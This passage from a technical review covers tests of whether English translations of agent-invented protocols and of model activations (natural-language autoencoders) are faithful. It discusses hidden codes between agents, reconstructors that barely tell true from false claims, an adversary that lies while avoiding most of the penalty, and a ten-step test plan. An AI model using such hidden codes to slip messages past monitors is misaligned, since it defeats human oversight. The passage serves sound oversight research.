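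Suau and colleagues had 16 models write word problems for each other using 2,450 expressions, in all 256 pairings. The most accurate pair, with GPT-5 writing and Gemini-3.1-Pro reading, scored 92.9%. The best result for a model reading its own text was 91.3%, so using the same model for both directions gave no clear advantage. But these models hadn't been trained together on the task, and nothing in particular would have led them to develop a code.

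The choice of writer made a large difference. Gemini-3.1-Pro and Gemma-3-27B recovered 64.8% of the expressions when Gemini wrote and Gemma read, but 4.4% when they swapped roles.

Using 16 readers also let the researchers work out whether the writer or the readers had caused a failure. If at least one reader recovered the expression, they took the word problem to be adequate and attributed any failures to the readers. If none did, they attributed the failure to the writer, which accounted for at least 73.6% of failures. When most readers recovered the same wrong expression, the text was probably clear but described the wrong thing, whereas scattered answers suggested that it was garbled.

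Failure with an outside translator doesn't prove that there is a hidden code. Allamanis and colleagues used one model for both directions because a model may misinterpret another model's descriptions. A tester should therefore check that the outside translator can translate plain, accurate descriptions before attributing the failure to F.

For an agent protocol, it is hard to find training data for the outsider. The outsider mustn't train on F's English, because it could then learn the hidden code too. It could train on messages paired with photo captions, but if F learned from the same captions, the two translators may share mistakes that the control would miss.

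A human back-translator is rarely practical, because nobody can write in a protocol that two networks have just invented. But a person can take the listener's place by reading the English and choosing from the same photos. Someone who reads "It's red" and must choose between the red circle and the red square will be right half the time, which exposes the apostrophe code. This test catches English that leaves out information the reader needs, but it can miss a false detail that doesn't affect the choice.

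### Can the reconstructor tell a true description from a false one?

Denamganaï's main argument is that people train an NLA on one game and use it for another. In training, the reconstructor never has to choose between candidates, so nothing rewards a description for ruling out alternatives. But someone overseeing a language model has to decide which of several possible accounts of an activation is true, without seeing the activation. A description can therefore work well for the reconstructor and still be of little use to the overseer.

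To test this, Denamganaï used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and activations from 40 real chatbot conversations. The reconstructor took the place of the human overseer. It turned each candidate description c into a vector, and the score was the similarity to the actual activation h:

score(c) = cos(G(c), h)

This is a generous stand-in for a person, because the reconstructor learned alongside the verbalizer and its output is compared with the real activation.

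In the easy version, each activation's own description was compared with descriptions of eight other activations, and it won all 320 comparisons. In the hard version, a language model made one claim in the description false and changed almost nothing else. The original then won only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7% across 35 conversations. Guessing would give 50%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the result is consistent with chance. Changing two or four claims instead of one made little difference.

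One description made nine claims, including that a user was asking about trademark compliance. The false version changed "trademark" to "copyright". On average, one-claim changes of this kind increased the angle between the reconstruction and the true activation by 0.06 degrees. Light paraphrases that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, and substituting the description of another activation increased it by 23.86 degrees. The reconstructor was therefore much more sensitive to rewording than to making a claim false.

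The text was still readable after the edits. Given a description with a false claim, the reconstructor picked the right activation out of 40 in 94.9% of cases, compared with 95.0% for the originals. The 60.2% may also reflect a weak preference for truth, since swapping single words without deliberately making a claim false gave results between 48% and 51%.

The study has serious limits. It is a draft that covers one NLA and reports a single run of each experiment. The judge model confirmed a change in meaning in only 48% of the one-claim edits, which left many planned comparisons empty. Denamganaï also assumes that the original description is true. Lek and colleagues found that the source text didn't support most of the claims they could check in released NLAs of this kind, so some comparisons may be between two false claims. Even a perfect judge of truth would have no reason to prefer either,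 which could pull the result towards 50%.

The false claims also concerned only the content of the conversation. A monitor that just read the conversation might have spotted them all, but Denamganaï hasn't yet tested such a monitor. Claims about what a model plans or intends matter more for oversight, but they remain untested and are much harder to label as true or false.

Denamganaï proposes rewarding NLAs for scoring true descriptions above closely matched false ones. Another suggestion is to delete claims instead of changing them. If the reconstructor is sensitive to truth, removing a false claim should improve the score. In a related test on their Opus 4.6 NLA, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing true claims damaged reconstruction more than removing false ones. This held on average but was noisy for individual texts, so they consider the reconstructor only a weak check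 on any single claim.

### Going through the claims one by one

Dingeto applied a similar idea to 1,517 specific claims in descriptions from the released Qwen NLA. A language model changed one claim at a time, and the reconstructor scored the description before and after:

drop = score of original − score with one claim changed

If the drop exceeded a threshold, Dingeto counted the claim as "grounded", meaning that the reconstruction depended on it. Only 4.2% of claims passed the lowest threshold, 2.1% the middle one and 1.6% the highest. These figures are lower bounds, because in a separate check the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But even if the true share were several times higher, most specific claims would have no noticeable effect on the score.

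One language model's edits changed only the intended claim 68.4% of the time. The faulty edits usually rewrote the surrounding text too, which made claims look about seven times more important to the reconstruction than they were. Dingeto used a different model, which made clean edits 99.3% of the time.

A claim can affect the score and still be false, as "market" was in the story about Mia. The tester therefore needs to know both whether each claim is true and whether the reconstruction depends on it.

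| | The returned message depends on the claim | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| True claim | The best evidence of a faithful translation | May come from general knowledge of captions |
| False claim | A private code or a consistent mistranslation | A false addition |

"A red square" for the red circle belongs in the bottom left, and the imaginary dog in the bottom right.

As a remedy, Dingeto proposes changing the network that produces the activations rather than changing the translators. The method, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), trains the network alongside simple classifiers that predict chosen facts from its activations. This pushes the network to keep those facts easy to read. With RECAP, new NLAs described the chosen facts in the artificial stories almost perfectly, and no codes appeared in any of five runs.

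The results were more modest for Pythia-160M, a small real language model. When an NLA's description included the claim that one of the chosen words appeared in the text, the claim was right 44% of the time with RECAP and 6% without. A separate classifier, or probe, that read the activation directly worked better. Dingeto also simulated an adversary who replaced true words with the false ones that lowered the reconstruction score least, which removed about 87% of the penalty for lying. With RECAP, the probe still ranked a true claim above a false one about 95% of the time, but without RECAP it did no better than guessing.

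This only works for facts that someone chose in advance. RECAP gave no advantage for other words, and most of the benefit for the chosen words disappeared within a few hundred steps of further training without the classifiers. A fact can also be easy to read from an activation but have little influence on what the model does.

Applying RECAP to agents would mean training the speaker so that a simple classifier could read, for example, colour and shape from its messages. That might suit someone designing a new system, but it would not help with an existing protocol, because retraining the speaker would change the protocol.

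### Comparing the English with what the speaker saw

Checking whether a claim is true requires evidence from outside the two translators. Šekrst and Geld argue that a good test of an explanation shouldn't depend on the explanation itself. They cite an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An analysis suggested that the model first represented "Texas". The researchers replaced that internal feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If they had been wrong about the feature, the answer probably wouldn't have changed that way.

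In a referential game, the tester can run a similar experiment, starting by checking each claim in the English translation against the photo the speaker saw. This catches the imaginary dog and most consistent mistranslations, but it doesn't show that a true claim came from the message. To find out whether a message means "giraffe" or "dry grass", the tester can edit the giraffe out of the photo, then the grass, and see which edit changes the speaker's message.

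Removing a giraffe from a photo may also change the picture's brightness or texture. Artificial scenes make it easier to change one thing at a time. A speaker may also switch between synonyms, so the tester should check whether the listener treats the two messages differently. The tester can't use the photo to check a claim about something outside it, such as what the speaker intends to do next.

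### A test plan for an agent protocol

Nobody seems to have run all of these controls on one protocol, and several have no known trial on agent-invented messages at all. A reasonable order would be:

| Step | Tried on agent-invented protocols? | Tried in other settings |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm that the listener needs the message | Yes | Language models that exchange internal states |
| 2. Set aside unseen messages and choose pass marks in advance | Unseen messages only | Unseen test data is standard in machine translation |
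| 3. Run the round trip and measure message recovery and listener agreement | In part, including a reverse trip between language-model agents | Code, human languages and NLAs |
| 4. Replace the English with "a photo" | No known trial | Code |
| 5. Search for copied symbols and count copies as failures | No known trial | Expression trees |
| 6. Paraphrase the English and reorder its sentences | No known trial | NLAs |
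| 7. Use a separately trained back-translator, and have people choose from the photos | In part, with a simulated human listener | NLAs, expression trees and human languages |
| 8. Change one claim at a time | No known trial | NLAs |
| 9. Check the claims against what the speaker saw | In part, with overall similarity scores | NLA claims checked against the source text |
| 10. Edit the scene and have the speaker send a new message | No known trial in this form | Changes to a language model's internal features |

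For step 9, Levy and colleagues compared whole translations with photos and captions, but did not check each claim.

Step 8 could be more informative for a referential game than it has been for NLAs, because the listener's choice lets the tester check the English against something outside the translators. Suppose F translates a message as "a giraffe standing by a tree". The tester changes "giraffe" to "zebra", has G translate both versions, and gives each result to the listener with one photo of a giraffe and one of a zebra. The listener should switch from the giraffe to the zebra. If it makes the same choice both times, the change probably didn't reach it. If it switches from the zebra to the giraffe, G has the two words reversed, and F may well have learned the same mistake.

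The tester also needs about 200 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of telling a true success rate of 60% from guessing, at the usual 5% significance level. Each comparison should use a different message, because testing one string on 200 photos would reveal much less about the translator than testing 200 strings.
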